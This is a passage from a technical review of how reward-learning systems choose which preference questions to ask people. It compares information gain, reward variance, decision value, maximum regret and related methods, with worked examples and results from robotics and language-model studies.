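| Close | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Wide | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The system asks the close question because it predicts a reliable answer, but the person's answer is not much better than a guess, and the system then treats it as strong evidence. As the assumed β grows, the person's uncertainty disappears from the formula, and information gain comes to depend only on how the candidates split between A and B. It then has the same weakness as vote split. If the assumed β is too low, the system asks about wider gaps than it needs to.

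A single β may not fit everyone, or even one person. Liu and colleagues point out that someone can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others. One remedy is to learn the response model along with the reward function. Bıyık and colleagues derive a version of their score for this, but it takes far more computation. A version that needs less computation scores information about the response model and the reward function together, so some of the questions may reveal how consistent the person is instead of what the person wants.

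Inattention can also distort what the robot learns. If someone doesn't notice how close the mug passes to the laptop, their indifference counts as evidence under a standard response model that the distance doesn't matter. Merker and colleagues give each feature a separate β, so the robot can direct the person's attention to the features it wants to learn about, and information gain then favours pairs that differ in those features.

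Systematic bias is harder to fix because the errors don't average out. If people tend to prefer longer responses even when they are no better, and the response model treats this as random noise, more answers will only make the system more confident that length is valuable.

### What inconsistent answers reveal

Some inconsistency in a person's answers is useful because it helps reveal the size of a reward gap. With β = 1, a person picks the higher-reward trajectory about 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so we can distinguish the two gaps by asking repeated or similar questions.

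We can use Fisher information to calculate how much inconsistency is best. For a person with consistency β, the information about a gap of size g is β² × p(1 − p), where p = σ(βg). For a given g, this is largest when βg is about 2.4, so the best β is about 2.4 for a gap of 1 and about 0.8 for a gap of 3.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses this effect to decide whom to ask. The system draws a random pair, then picks the person whose answer should most improve its beliefs. The paper tests two measures of improvement, one equivalent to information gain. In a simulation about restaurant recommendations, the system had 21 people to choose from, with β values from 0 to 4, and asked 100 questions. Choosing the person this way worked better than always asking the most consistent one, asking someone at random, or always asking someone with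 β = 1.

The best person to ask changed during learning. At first the system mostly asked consistent people, who could reliably tell it which option was better. Later it asked less consistent people, whose occasional mistakes helped it estimate how much better that option was. This works only because the simulation gave the system each person's true consistency (β), since comparisons alone can't separate a person's consistency from the size of the reward gap between the options.

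## Whether these scores pick extreme cases and miss intermediate ones

The worry about extreme cases rests on five premises:

1. Scores based on disagreement or information favour queries on which the candidate reward functions differ strongly.
2. The candidates differ most strongly about extreme cases.
3. The person will answer only a limited number of questions, and extreme cases use up most of them.
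4. Answers about extreme cases reveal little about intermediate cases.
5. Most of the system's decisions turn on intermediate cases.

If all five are true, a system can learn a lot about the reward function and still make bad decisions. Nobody seems to have published the whole argument, but some papers support parts of it.

Premise 4 has the best formal support. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies what a system can learn by watching someone's decisions. In its main example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. The loss is c for treating someone who isn't having one and 1 − c for failing to treat someone who is. The doctor minimizes expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c.

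If every patient is clearly having a heart attack or clearly isn't, all doctors make the same decisions, whatever their value of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then determine c, however many decisions it has to work with. Borderline patients do reveal it. To estimate c to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how common patients near the doctor's threshold are. With ε and δ both at 0.05, that is 74 decisions if p_c is 1 and 738 if it is 0.1.

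The same example counts against premise 2, at least for information gain. Suppose the system can choose which patient to ask about and considers every c from 0 to 1 equally likely. If a patient's probability of a heart attack is q, the reward gap between treating and not treating is q − c. The spread of that gap across the values of c is the same for every q, so reward variance doesn't distinguish borderline patients from obvious ones. But if the doctor makes no mistakes, information gain is zero when q is 0 or 1 and peaks at 1 bit when q is 0.5.

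### A mild shortcut and an extreme one

Information gain does go wrong in this invented example. A robot normally takes a safe route, which has a reward of 0. It could instead take a mild shortcut, M, or an extreme one, E. The person may like or dislike each shortcut, so M has a reward of +1 or −1 and E has a reward of +8 or −8. All four combinations are equally likely, and β is 1. Only M will be available when the robot is in use.

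The robot can ask the person to compare either shortcut with the safe route.

| Question | Reward variance | Answer variance | Information gain (bits) | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E or the safe route? | 64 | 0.25 | 0.996 | 0 |
| M or the safe route? | 1 | 0.05 | 0.160 | 0.231 |

The person will almost never make a mistake about E, so the answer provides nearly a full bit of information, but it doesn't change what the robot does. Only the answer about M is useful, even though it is wrong 27% of the time. Half the time the person picks M, which raises M's expected reward from 0 to 0.46, and the robot takes M. Otherwise the robot keeps to the safe route. The decision value is therefore half of 0.46, or 0.23.

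Reward variance, answer variance and information gain all pick the useless question. (Vote split is 0.25 for both, so it can't choose between them.)

The example assumes that liking E is unrelated to liking M, but the two often go together, since someone who enjoys one shortcut will probably enjoy another. An answer about M is right 73% of the time. Because an answer about E is almost always right, it predicts the preference about M about as often as the two preferences match. Asking about E therefore reveals more about M than asking about M directly if the preferences match more than 73% of the time, which is a correlation of about 0.46. At a correlation of 0.8, asking about E has a decision value of 0.40, compared with 0.23 for asking about M.

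Even with no correlation, the mistake uses up only one question. Once the person has answered, the information gain from asking about E a second time drops to 0.004 bits, and the question's reward variance drops from 64 to about 0.09. M then scores higher than E on both measures.

The problem gets worse as the number of extreme questions grows. Suppose there are 20 extreme shortcuts, unrelated to each other and to M, and the person will answer 15 questions. Every unanswered extreme question scores higher than a question about M, so the system asks 15 extreme questions. It gains 14.9 bits but learns nothing about M. If it had asked about M all 15 times and the person's mistakes were independent, it would have chosen correctly 97% of the time. If the person answered 25 questions instead, the system would ask about all 20 extremes and then about M five times, and would choose correctly 88% of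 the time.

A system that chooses queries by reward variance can get stuck even with a single extreme question. The one-sided mug query from the section on disagreement had a reward variance of 26, and the variance is still 26 after the person gives the expected answer. Unless something prevents repeat queries, the system will ask the same question forever.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal et al., 2024) makes a similar criticism of information gain. Information gain counts uncertainty about reward function parameters that affect only a few trajectories as much as uncertainty about parameters that affect nearly all of them. It also doesn't account for where the system will use the reward function.

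They tested this by learning a reward function in one setting and using it in another. In one simulation, they asked questions about feeding a patient with one model of robot arm, then used the learned reward function with a different model. In another, they asked for comparisons between comments from a Reddit forum about veterinary advice, then used the reward function to judge comments about philosophy. Simulated people gave all the answers. In both simulations, choosing questions by information gain worked less well than using scores that took the second setting into account. This is good evidence that information gain favors questions about things that won't matter, but it doesn't show that those questions were about extreme cases.

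### Large questions and lopsided ones

The word "extreme" can describe two different kinds of question. Suppose the mug robot must decide whether ten centimetres of extra clearance is worth two extra seconds. Each extra second reduces the reward by 1 unit, and four equally likely candidate reward functions assign ten centimetres of clearance 1, 1.5, 2.5 or 3 units. The rewards are linear and the numbers are invented. The last column gives the decision value for the ten-centimetre decision.

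| Question | Reward gaps | Reward variance | Information gain (bits) | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is 10 cm worth 2 seconds? | −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Is 50 cm worth 10 seconds? | −5, −2.5, 2.5, 5 | 15.6 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Is 1 metre worth 1 second? | 9, 14, 24, 29 | 62.5 | Under 0.001 | 0 |

Reward variance picks the question about a metre, even though every candidate reward function predicts the same answer to it, so the answer can't help choose between them. Information gain picks the question about 50 centimetres, which is the everyday ten-centimetre decision multiplied by five. This is a better choice because the person's preference is the same but five times as strong, which makes it much easier to report. We therefore learn more about the ten-centimetre decision by asking about 50 centimetres than by asking about ten.

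So if rewards are linear, it makes sense that information gain favours questions with larger differences between trajectories. But people's preferences are often nonlinear. Somebody might wait two seconds for the mug to be ten centimetres further away but refuse to wait ten seconds for fifty centimetres, because the mug would be far enough away before then. From that refusal, a robot that assumes linear rewards would be almost certain that this person doesn't think ten centimetres is worth two seconds.

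### Fitting a straight line

Statisticians have long known this problem from a simpler task. Suppose an experimenter wants to fit a straight line to ten noisy measurements and can choose where to take them, anywhere from −1 to +1. The variance of the estimated slope is inversely proportional to the sum of the measurements' squared distances from their mean position. That sum is 10 with five measurements at each end and 4.07 with all ten evenly spaced. Splitting the measurements equally between the ends is the best design if the true relationship is a straight line.

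Suppose instead that the experimenter measures how much someone likes different speeds, and the person likes a moderate speed best. The true reward is 1 − x², which is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. The fitted line is flat at about 0, so it is wrong by 1 in the middle. The experimenter can't detect this error from the data, because a straight line can always pass through the averages at two points. More measurements at the ends would increase the experimenter's confidence in the line without correcting it.

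Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, concluded that when the fitted curve may have the wrong shape, the best design in typical situations is very close to the one you would choose by ignoring noise and guarding only against the wrong shape. Moving just two of the ten measurements to the middle gives some protection. It is enough to reveal a large curve, and it increases the variance of the estimated slope by only 25%.

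The robot that played mini-golf made the same mistake with its linear candidates. The parallel isn't exact, because a comparison gives one of two answers instead of a measurement, so moving the two trajectories further apart helps little beyond a certain gap.

### Where the questions fell in practice

The experimental evidence is mixed. In Reddy and colleagues' navigation task, the queries chosen for uncertainty clustered around intermediate cases, at the boundaries of the goal and the trap.

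*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) points out that the most informative queries in simulated driving needn't be realistic. In its example, the two drives reveal a lot about avoiding collisions and staying in lane, but neither looks like anything a driver would do. That paper and *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead show trajectories that are each the best under some plausible reward function.

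Shen and colleagues plotted the comparisons that different scores selected in a small artificial problem, where the true reward had two peaks on a flat map. In each round, the system sampled 1,000 random points and chose 200 comparisons. Picking the widest predicted reward gaps tended to produce comparisons between a few extreme points and many others, which the researchers thought might be less informative. BatchBALD, which estimates information gain, picked varied comparisons without any clear pattern. The researchers judged these patterns by eye on only one problem, but the result fits the calculations above. The tendency to pick extremes is strongest for scores that directly favour large gaps.

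An older paper, *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), tested eight active learning methods with five models on four datasets for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. The methods included choosing the examples whose answers the model was least sure of, choosing by information gain, and choosing examples unlike those the model already had. Overall, none of them beat picking examples at random, and some did worse. This was true even on a small sports dataset with only 20 possible answers.

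To find out why, the researchers recorded how confident a model was in the right answer to each question during training. In the largest human-written dataset, the model never learned 25–30% of the questions. Many of these required reading text in the picture, or outside knowledge such as what the badge on a car stands for, and most were not labelling errors. The active learning methods chose large numbers of these questions early on, and moved to easier ones only as they ran out. When the researchers removed half of the pool, mainly questions of this kind, active learning needed only a third to a half as many examples as random selection. Removing 25% or 10% of the pool helped less.

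As with the 20 extreme shortcuts, unusual questions came first and used up the budget, but for a different reason. The robot learned whether the person liked E, which was useless to know, whereas these models couldn't learn from the answers at all, so their uncertainty stayed high and the methods kept picking similar questions. Current models can read text in pictures, so those particular questions would no longer be a problem. The equivalent in reward learning would be pairs of trajectories that differ in something none of the candidate reward functions can represent.

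### Language models in 2026

Two studies from 2026 tested choosing pairs with large predicted gaps, and they came to different conclusions.

Lee and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. DPO trains a language model on preferences without fitting a separate reward model. Their active method picked the prompts where the model's responses were most uncertain, then the pairs of responses with the widest gap in reward, as implied by the model itself. They tried this on four models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, for harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. Other AI models judged the responses.

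Choosing pairs this way gave little or no improvement over random pairs in how often the judges preferred the trained model's responses, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did make training more stable for one small model, Gemma-2B. When that model trained on random pairs for harmlessness, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 10 to 12 points with two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. With chosen pairs, its accuracy stayed about the same.

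We would expect this if wide gaps are uninformative, but there are other explanations. Oh and colleagues think random pairs did well because all the responses came from the model in training, so almost any pair was relevant. They also didn't test a method that picks moderate gaps, so we can't tell whether the wide gaps were the problem or there was nothing to gain from choosing pairs.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that wide quality gaps between paired responses helped. They generated responses to each prompt with 30 language models, so quality varied a lot, and a large language model judged the chosen pair. An ensemble predicted each response's reward and a margin of error. One of their new methods, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest reward gap plausible within those margins. An existing method, InfoMax, picks the pair with the widest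 plausible range for the probability that one response is preferred to the other.

In an invented example, suppose the predicted gap is 4, give or take 1, for one pair and 0, give or take 2, for another. DeltaUCB picks the first pair because its plausible gap goes up to 5, compared with 2 for the second. InfoMax picks the second because the probability of the expected answer ranges from 0.12 to 0.88 for that pair, but only from 0.95 to 0.99 for the first.

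DeltaUCB and a related method that draws its predictions at random did better than the existing methods for training both language models and reward models. They matched or beat the results from standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels. If the worry about missing intermediate cases were right, InfoMax should have done best instead.

Part of the explanation may be that, in this kind of training, a pair is both evidence about what the judge likes and an example of what to write and what to avoid. A pair with a wide gap is a clearer example, even if the judge's choice was easy to predict. But this doesn't explain why the reward models improved too. Perhaps the judge made fewer mistakes on pairs with wide gaps, or the reward models needed to see very bad responses to recognise them. Whatever the reason, the result is a counterexample to the idea that pairs with wide gaps make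 poor training data.

It also conflicts with Shen and colleagues' result on language models, where picking the widest gaps did worse than using a score that penalises wide gaps. The two studies used different response pools, training methods and tests, so it is hard to say which of these differences explains the conflict.

### Optimisers look for extremes

Premise 5 is that decisions depend on intermediate cases. A serious argument for the opposite view is that a system searching for the highest reward will tend to end up at an extreme. *Edge instantiation* credits Stuart Russell with the observation that maximising some aspects of a solution tends to push all the unconstrained ones to extreme values. For example, a system told to produce as many smiles as possible will make each one as small as it can. People had behaviour somewhere in the middle in mind when they answered the questions,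 but the system won't stay there.

Language models show a mild form of this. In *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, Eisenstein and colleagues found that even picking the highest-scoring of several responses favours those on which reward models are more likely to disagree. Optimisation and a disagreement-based score therefore favour the same kind of response, so asking about these responses may be exactly right.

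The shortcut example leads to the same conclusion if E is available when the robot is in use. Asking about E then has a decision value of 4.00 instead of 0, because half the time the robot discovers a shortcut worth 8. This is 17 times the value of asking about M, so asking about E is better even if there is only a 6% chance that E will be available.

Missing intermediate cases is less of a problem than it may seem, because the reward gap in each one is small and a mistake about it does little harm. These cases matter only because there are so many of them. The intermediate case M matters more than the extreme case E if the robot meets M a thousand times as often, but not if it meets M only ten times as often.

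However, the extreme cases that an optimiser finds aren't always the ones that an ensemble disagrees about. The dangerous cases are those that the learned reward function overrates, and all the members of an ensemble can overrate the same thing. ReQueST's highest-reward queries target these cases, and in the navigation task its reward model rarely rated a neutral or unsafe position as good. These queries were also about extremes, but the system chose them because it was about to act on them.

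### When extreme questions mislead

The worry is justified when all of these conditions hold:

1. The score favours extreme questions. Reward variance does this whenever the candidates disagree about the size of a large gap, even if they all predict the same answer. Information gain does it only when the candidates disagree about the direction of the gap.
2. The answers don't carry over to intermediate cases. A designer can estimate this by drawing pairs of rewards from the candidates and counting how often liking the extreme option goes with liking the intermediate one. If that is less often than the person would answer the intermediate question correctly, the extreme question is a poor substitute. The estimate will be too optimistic if the true reward curves in a way that no candidate can represent.
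3. The budget runs out first. A few unrelated extremes cost a few questions. Dozens of them, or a score that doesn't fall after an answer, can use up all the questions that the person is willing to answer.
4. The system will rarely have to choose among the extremes, even after it has searched for the highest reward it can find. "Rarely" has to take the stakes into account: in the shortcut example, it meant less than about 6% of the time.

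## Scoring queries by the decision they inform

Decision value is zero for any question that can't change what the system does, such as one about a shortcut the robot could never take. Calculating decision value takes a lot of computation, but researchers have found ways to reduce this, as well as substitute measures that still depend on the system's behaviour.

### The best pair to recommend is also the best question

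Suppose a system can recommend any of 506 products and can ask which of two the person prefers. To score all 127,765 possible pairs, it has to find the best of the 506 products for each of the two possible answers to each pair. That means computing about 129 million expected rewards, each an average over all the candidate reward functions.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, showed that the system can skip the search after each answer. It can score the pair as a recommendation instead:

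recommendation value(A, B) = E[max(R(A), R(B))]

A pair's recommendation value is what the person gets on average by taking whichever of the two they like better. If people always answer correctly, the pair with the highest recommendation value also has the highest decision value.

To see why, suppose a question compares A and B, and the system would recommend product A′ if the person picked A and B′ if they picked B. If the system offered A′ and B′ directly, the person couldn't do worse, because they could still take A′ whenever they would have picked A, and B′ otherwise. So for every question there is a pair of recommendations worth at least as much as acting on the answer. Conversely, if the system uses a recommended pair as a question, it can hand over the product the person picks, so the question is worth at least as much as the recommendation. The highest values of the two scores must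 therefore be equal.

Searching for the best question by recommendation value instead of decision value saves a lot of time, but is still too slow. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports that, on a dataset of 506 houses, the search took two weeks by decision value and two days by recommendation value. A greedy method took about a second. It starts with the product that has the highest expected reward, then adds the one that most increases the recommendation value.

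For pairs, the greedy method always reaches at least 75% of the highest possible recommendation value when answers are correct. That value includes what the system would have achieved without asking anything, so if the best single product already provides 75% of the maximum, a useless question meets the guarantee. But in simulations with 187 rental homes, the method usually found the best home within 10 to 15 questions.

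When people make mistakes according to the usual response model, the best pair to recommend may not be the best pair to ask about. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that asking about it is worth at most 0.28/β less than asking the best question. With β = 1, the loss is at most 0.28, a reward gap so small that a person would pick the worse of two options 43% of the time.

Their laptop example is also relevant to the worry about extreme cases. One laptop has a speed of 1 and a battery life of 0.05, and another has the reverse. Of two more moderate laptops, one has a speed of 0.5 and a battery life of 0.6, and the other has the reverse. The customer is equally likely to be a video editor, who cares only about speed, or a business traveller, who cares only about battery life. If answers are always correct, the customer's choice between any two laptops reveals which kind of customer it is, so all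 six pairs have the same decision value, 0.45.

The two pairs no longer tie when customers' answers are noisy. With β = 5, a value added here for illustration, the extreme pair has a decision value of 0.44 and the moderate pair 0.09, because customers can hardly tell the moderate laptops apart. So choosing queries by decision value doesn't, in general, avoid extreme cases.

### When the options are policies

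A robot usually has far more options than a shop. With three possible actions in each of 20 states, it has about 3.5 billion policies. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2017), in *Approximately-Optimal Queries for Planning in Reward-Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, show how to build a good question without listing them all. If answers are always correct, the robot loses nothing by asking only about policies it might adopt, for the same reason as with products. The method goes as follows:

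1. Find π₁, the policy with the highest expected reward.
2. Find π₂, the policy that maximises the sum over candidates r of P(r) × max(Vᵣ(π₂) − Vᵣ(π₁), 0), where Vᵣ is the total reward a policy earns under r.
3. Turn the comparison between these policies into a comparison between short trajectories, which people can judge more easily. The robot looks for trajectories whose comparison best predicts which policy the person would have picked.

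The sum in step 2 counts only the candidates under which π₂ beats π₁. Suppose there are three equally likely candidates. One policy beats π₁ by 6 under the first and loses by 9 under each of the others. It scores 2, although it is worse than π₁ by 4 on average. Another policy beats π₁ by 1 under two candidates and loses by 3 under the third, so it scores only 0.67. Comparing π₁ with the first policy is the better question because the person will pick that policy only if it is much better. Finding π₂ can take a long time when there are many candidates.

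Zhang and colleagues also tested a driving task with five candidate reward functions. Some favour avoiding other cars, with or without a preferred lane, and one favours hitting them. In one situation, the car has three possible paths. The useful question compares the middle path with either outer path, because the answer shows whether the person wants to hit another car. Disagreement here means the distance between the trajectories that different candidates favour, so choosing by disagreement picks the two outer paths, which are furthest apart.

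In this example, the disagreement score picks the extremes and misses a more useful question. But the outer paths are extreme only in their position on the road. The more useful question compares a path that leads to a collision with one that doesn't, so the reward gap between its paths is probably larger for a considerate driver.

In a simulated rock-collecting task, the method did better than disagreement and another rule of thumb when the person chose between two trajectories, but its lead shrank when there were more to choose from. The simulated people never made mistakes, which favours any method that asks only about realistic options. When answers are noisy, the mug robot learns more about whether 10 centimetres of clearance is worth 2 seconds by asking whether 50 centimetres is worth 10 seconds, even though it doesn't face that choice. If answers were perfect, the two questions would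 be equally useful.

Zhang and colleagues designed their method for a robot that can ask only one question. They found that when the robot could ask many, other approaches could do better, such as ruling out about half of the remaining candidates each time. Scoring one question at a time can miss questions that help only in combination. Suppose a shortcut has two features, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to the person, and a fixed penalty of 1. The safe route is worth 0. Learning that the person likes one feature raises the shortcut's expected reward from −1 to 0, which is no better than the safe route, so either question alone has a decision value of zero. Together they are worth 0.25, because there is a one-in-four chance that the person likes both features, which would make the shortcut worth 1.

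### Maximum regret

In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) look for two plausible reward functions that would lead to serious mistakes if the robot confused them, and show the person the best trajectory under each. They don't compute what the robot would do after each answer.

They start from the observation that many different reward weights lead to the same behaviour. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated driving task and found the best path for each. The weights varied smoothly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, so learning the weights more precisely often wouldn't have changed how the car drove.

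Let A be the best trajectory under the weights w, and B the best under w′. The score for comparing them is

P(w) × P(w′) × [regret of B under w + regret of A under w′]

In the mug example from the first section, doing B costs 2 if the clearance candidate is correct, and doing A costs 1 if the speed candidate is. With each candidate at 0.50, the score is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. After the person picks A, the probabilities are 0.77 and 0.23 and the score falls to 0.53. (Wilde and colleagues measure regret as a ratio of costs or rewards instead of a difference. A ratio changes if every reward goes up by the same amount, even though no comparison does.)

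A pair of identical trajectories scores zero. A lopsided question, such as the one about a mug passing close to someone's face, can't come up unless some plausible reward function ranks that trajectory first. The score favours large reward gaps, but only between trajectories that the robot might choose.

Wilde and colleagues compared this with information gain on three simulated tasks, with 200 runs of ten questions each. Path error is the fraction by which the learned path is worse than the best one.

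| Task | Path error, maximum regret | Path error, information gain | Correct answers, maximum regret | Correct answers, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, four features | Lower between questions 2 and 8 | Slightly lower at the end | 94% | 84% |
| Driving, more features | Mean and median near 0 by question 8 | Median about 0.05 after question 10 | 96% | 92% |
| Crossing a site with 18 marked areas | Near 0 in almost all runs by question 5 | Mean about 0.15 at question 8 | 99% | 99% |

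On the first task, information gain learned more accurate weights, but both methods produced about equally good final behaviour. On the other two, both methods learned the weights poorly, but maximum regret still found good paths. Maximum regret also led to fewer wrong answers in both driving tasks, since trajectories that would cause high regret tend to be easy to tell apart.

The method needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any reward function. Wilde and colleagues sampled 200 sets of weights for the driving tasks and computed a path for each in advance, which gave 40,000 possible pairs. Their optimiser sometimes returned a poor path, so they also checked each result against a list of stored paths. Ellis and colleagues consider the need for a planner the method's main practical problem. Meeting that need would be much harder for a robot that takes hours to train on each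 new reward function. Wilde and colleagues didn't test the method with people.

### Information Directed Reward Learning

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, also compare plausible best policies but let the robot ask about something other than those policies. In their example, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The grid contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and the robot has only four moves. It can ask the person to rate any of the foods.

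Two routes could be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the choice between them depends only on the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function asks about all four foods, but Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) needs only two questions.

It repeats these steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the current belief and find a good policy for each. This is called Thompson sampling.
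2. Pick the two policies whose difference in *return*, the total reward a policy earns on average, is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference.
4. Update the belief, and refresh the set of policies from time to time.

When it stops asking, the robot trains a final policy on the average reward function under its belief.

Suppose, for illustration, that the food ratings are independent and each has a variance of 1. If one route gets the apple and the other gets the corn, their returns differ by R(apple) − R(corn), which has a variance of 2. A perfect rating of the apple reduces this variance to 1, and a perfect rating of the corn then reduces it to 0. Rating only the cherry or the pear leaves it at 2. Like the method for choosing medical treatments in the first section, IDRL maximises information gain, but only about a quantity that affects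 the decision.

Lindner and colleagues chose the difference in return between policies, rather than which policy is best, because tracking a probability for every possible policy would be intractable. Also, if two policies earn nearly the same reward, it hardly matters which is better.

IDRL can use ratings or comparisons of short clips, whereas maximum regret is limited to comparisons of complete trajectories. Its queries can also be about behaviour that the robot would never choose, so they could include the question about 50 centimetres of clearance.

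In the simulated driving task, Lindner and colleagues sampled 200 reward functions, trained a policy for each, and treated a comparison between any two policies as a possible question. Over 30 runs, IDRL found better policies with fewer questions than the alternatives, including maximum regret, but it was only slightly better than ordinary information gain.

The difference was much larger in two tasks built in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. A simulated swimmer or four-legged "ant" had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated clips from all along the corridor. The table shows the regret after 20 questions.

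| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL, policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, policies updated 4 times | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by ordinary information gain did no better than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions over the whole corridor. IDRL first selected clips near the starting position, then clips further along as the robot learned to go further. In the swimmer task, it found a much better policy, though its learned reward function was not necessarily more accurate overall.

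It also took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the other methods. Updating the policies only once cut this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant. The extra time might be worthwhile when answers are expensive, as with twenty ratings from a surgeon, but might not be for twenty clicks from a paid rater.

To scale the method up, Lindner and colleagues used a neural network as the reward model and kept only three candidate policies, which they trained alongside the main one. They tested it on eight standard MuJoCo tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons and five runs each. On average it learned faster than random questions and ordinary information gain, but the results were uneven. It clearly did best on hopping, did about as well as the others on two-legged walking, and did worse than random questions on cheetah running. They suspect that much of the variation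 came from which clips were available to ask about. The method took roughly 80 hours instead of 20.

### Choosing what counts as similar

Planning a policy for every sampled reward function is often impractical. Ellis and colleagues avoid it by letting the designer define what it means for two reward functions to be similar. The designer supplies an alignment metric f(R, R′), which is higher when the two functions agree on whatever matters in use. The score for a question Q is

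Σ over answers a of E[P(a | R) × P(a | R′) × f(R, R′)] / E[P(a | R)]

where R and R′ are independent draws from the current belief. If two reward functions both predict an answer well, they will both remain plausible after it. The score is high when the functions that survive together are similar.

In the first mug example, let f be 0 if two candidates choose the same trajectory and −1 if they choose differently. Before any question, two randomly drawn candidates choose differently half the time, so the expected value of f is −0.50. Asking about A and B raises it to −0.31. Asking which side of a laptop the mug should pass leaves it at −0.50, because no laptop is present and the answer doesn't affect the choice between A and B.

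Computing the score requires only one set of samples from the current belief, and the system can reuse those samples for every possible question. Ordinary information gain is the special case where f is the logarithm of a reward function's updated probability.

Ellis and colleagues tried three metrics:

- *Log-likelihood* asks how well each reward function predicts the answers that the other would give to a chosen set of comparisons.
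- *EPIC distance* measures how far apart two reward functions are after removing differences that never affect which policy is best, such as the potential shaping described earlier.
- *ρ-projection* turns the rewards of a chosen set of trajectories into shares that add up to one, then compares the shares. In the mug example, the clearance candidate gives A and B shares of 0.88 and 0.12, while the speed candidate gives them 0.27 and 0.73.

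The designer can choose comparisons or trajectories from the place where the system will work, even if the person answers questions about somewhere else.

The first experiment used artificial trajectories with 15 features and 50 randomly drawn true reward functions. All the features followed the same bell curve in the setting where the person answered questions, but ten of them clustered tightly around −1 or +1 in the setting where the system would use the reward function. Log-likelihood and ρ-projection both beat information gain, and each did best when judged by its own metric.

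In the robot feeding simulation, the unknown was where the person wanted the spoon, so the reward was non-linear. All three metrics outperformed information gain across 100 runs. Across their experiments, Ellis and colleagues report improvements of up to 85% in learning reward functions that transfer to a new setting.

The metric used for the final evaluation isn't always the best one for choosing questions, though. When Ellis and colleagues moved from comments about veterinary advice to comments about philosophy, choosing questions by log-likelihood eventually worked better than choosing them by ρ-projection, even when the results were evaluated by ρ-projection. They suggest that this may be because the questions were chosen one at a time, or because some metrics suit some settings better.

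The comments were real, but the preferences were random weightings of features such as reading difficulty and offensiveness. So the experiment tests a change in the kind of text, not whether people judge the two subjects by the same standards.

### Thompson sampling for language models

Language models are too large for most of this planning, but they can write several responses to a prompt and compare those. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, use *dueling Thompson sampling*. It keeps a Gaussian belief over only the last layer of the reward model, about 512 numbers, and picks each pair as follows:

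1. Draw one reward function from the belief.
2. Take the response it scores highest.
3. Choose a rival for that response. One option is to pick at random from the strong responses, with better ones more likely. The other is to take the response whose chance of beating the first is most uncertain.

A setting α mixes the two ways of choosing the rival. The first response is always one that could plausibly be the best, so the questions stay close to what the model might end up writing. But the method doesn't compute how the answer to a question would change the model's behaviour, so it is only loosely based on decision value.

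Cercola and colleagues tested it on a very small language model with 70 million parameters. A larger reward model gave the answers in place of people. The table shows how often the learned reward model predicted the preferred response to new prompts.

| Choice of pair | 1,400 answers, three runs | 3,500 answers, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain rival (α = 0) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| Equal mix (α = 0.5) | 59.7% | 61.6% |
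| Strong rival (α = 1) | 59.3% | 63.5% |
| Two random responses | 56.1% | 54.9% |

Every version beat random pairs. With 1,400 answers, the method of choosing the rival made almost no difference. With 3,500, strong rivals did best, and Cercola and colleagues suggest that exploring becomes less useful once the reward model is fairly accurate. That is plausible, but the evidence is a single run, and accuracy for random pairs fell with more data, so the results may be very noisy. The test also measured only the reward model's accuracy. A method that focuses on likely decisions should show its advantage in what the trained model writes, but they leave measuring that to future work.

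### If the setting or the task changes

All these methods depend on a description of what the system will do, and that description may be wrong. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL is designed for one environment and may not be the best way to learn a reward function that works in others. In their food example, if someone removed a wall and the pear came within reach, the robot using IDRL would have learned nothing about pears, whereas a robot that had asked all four questions would know what to do.

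Instead of guessing, the robot can ask about the pear before setting off, as long as someone is available to answer and the robot has kept its full belief, which still marks the pear's rating as uncertain. The average reward function alone doesn't record that uncertainty.

How much carries over to new situations also depends on the features. Wilde and colleagues checked whether a small path error in one driving situation predicted a small one in others. The correlation was 0.92 with four features and 0.80 with more, compared with 0.28 and 0.27 when they used errors in the weights as the predictor. So path error can be a better guide to new situations than error in the weights. But when the features described particular areas of a site, neither kind of error predicted how the robot would do on trips between other places, since it had no reason to ask about areas it had never crossed.

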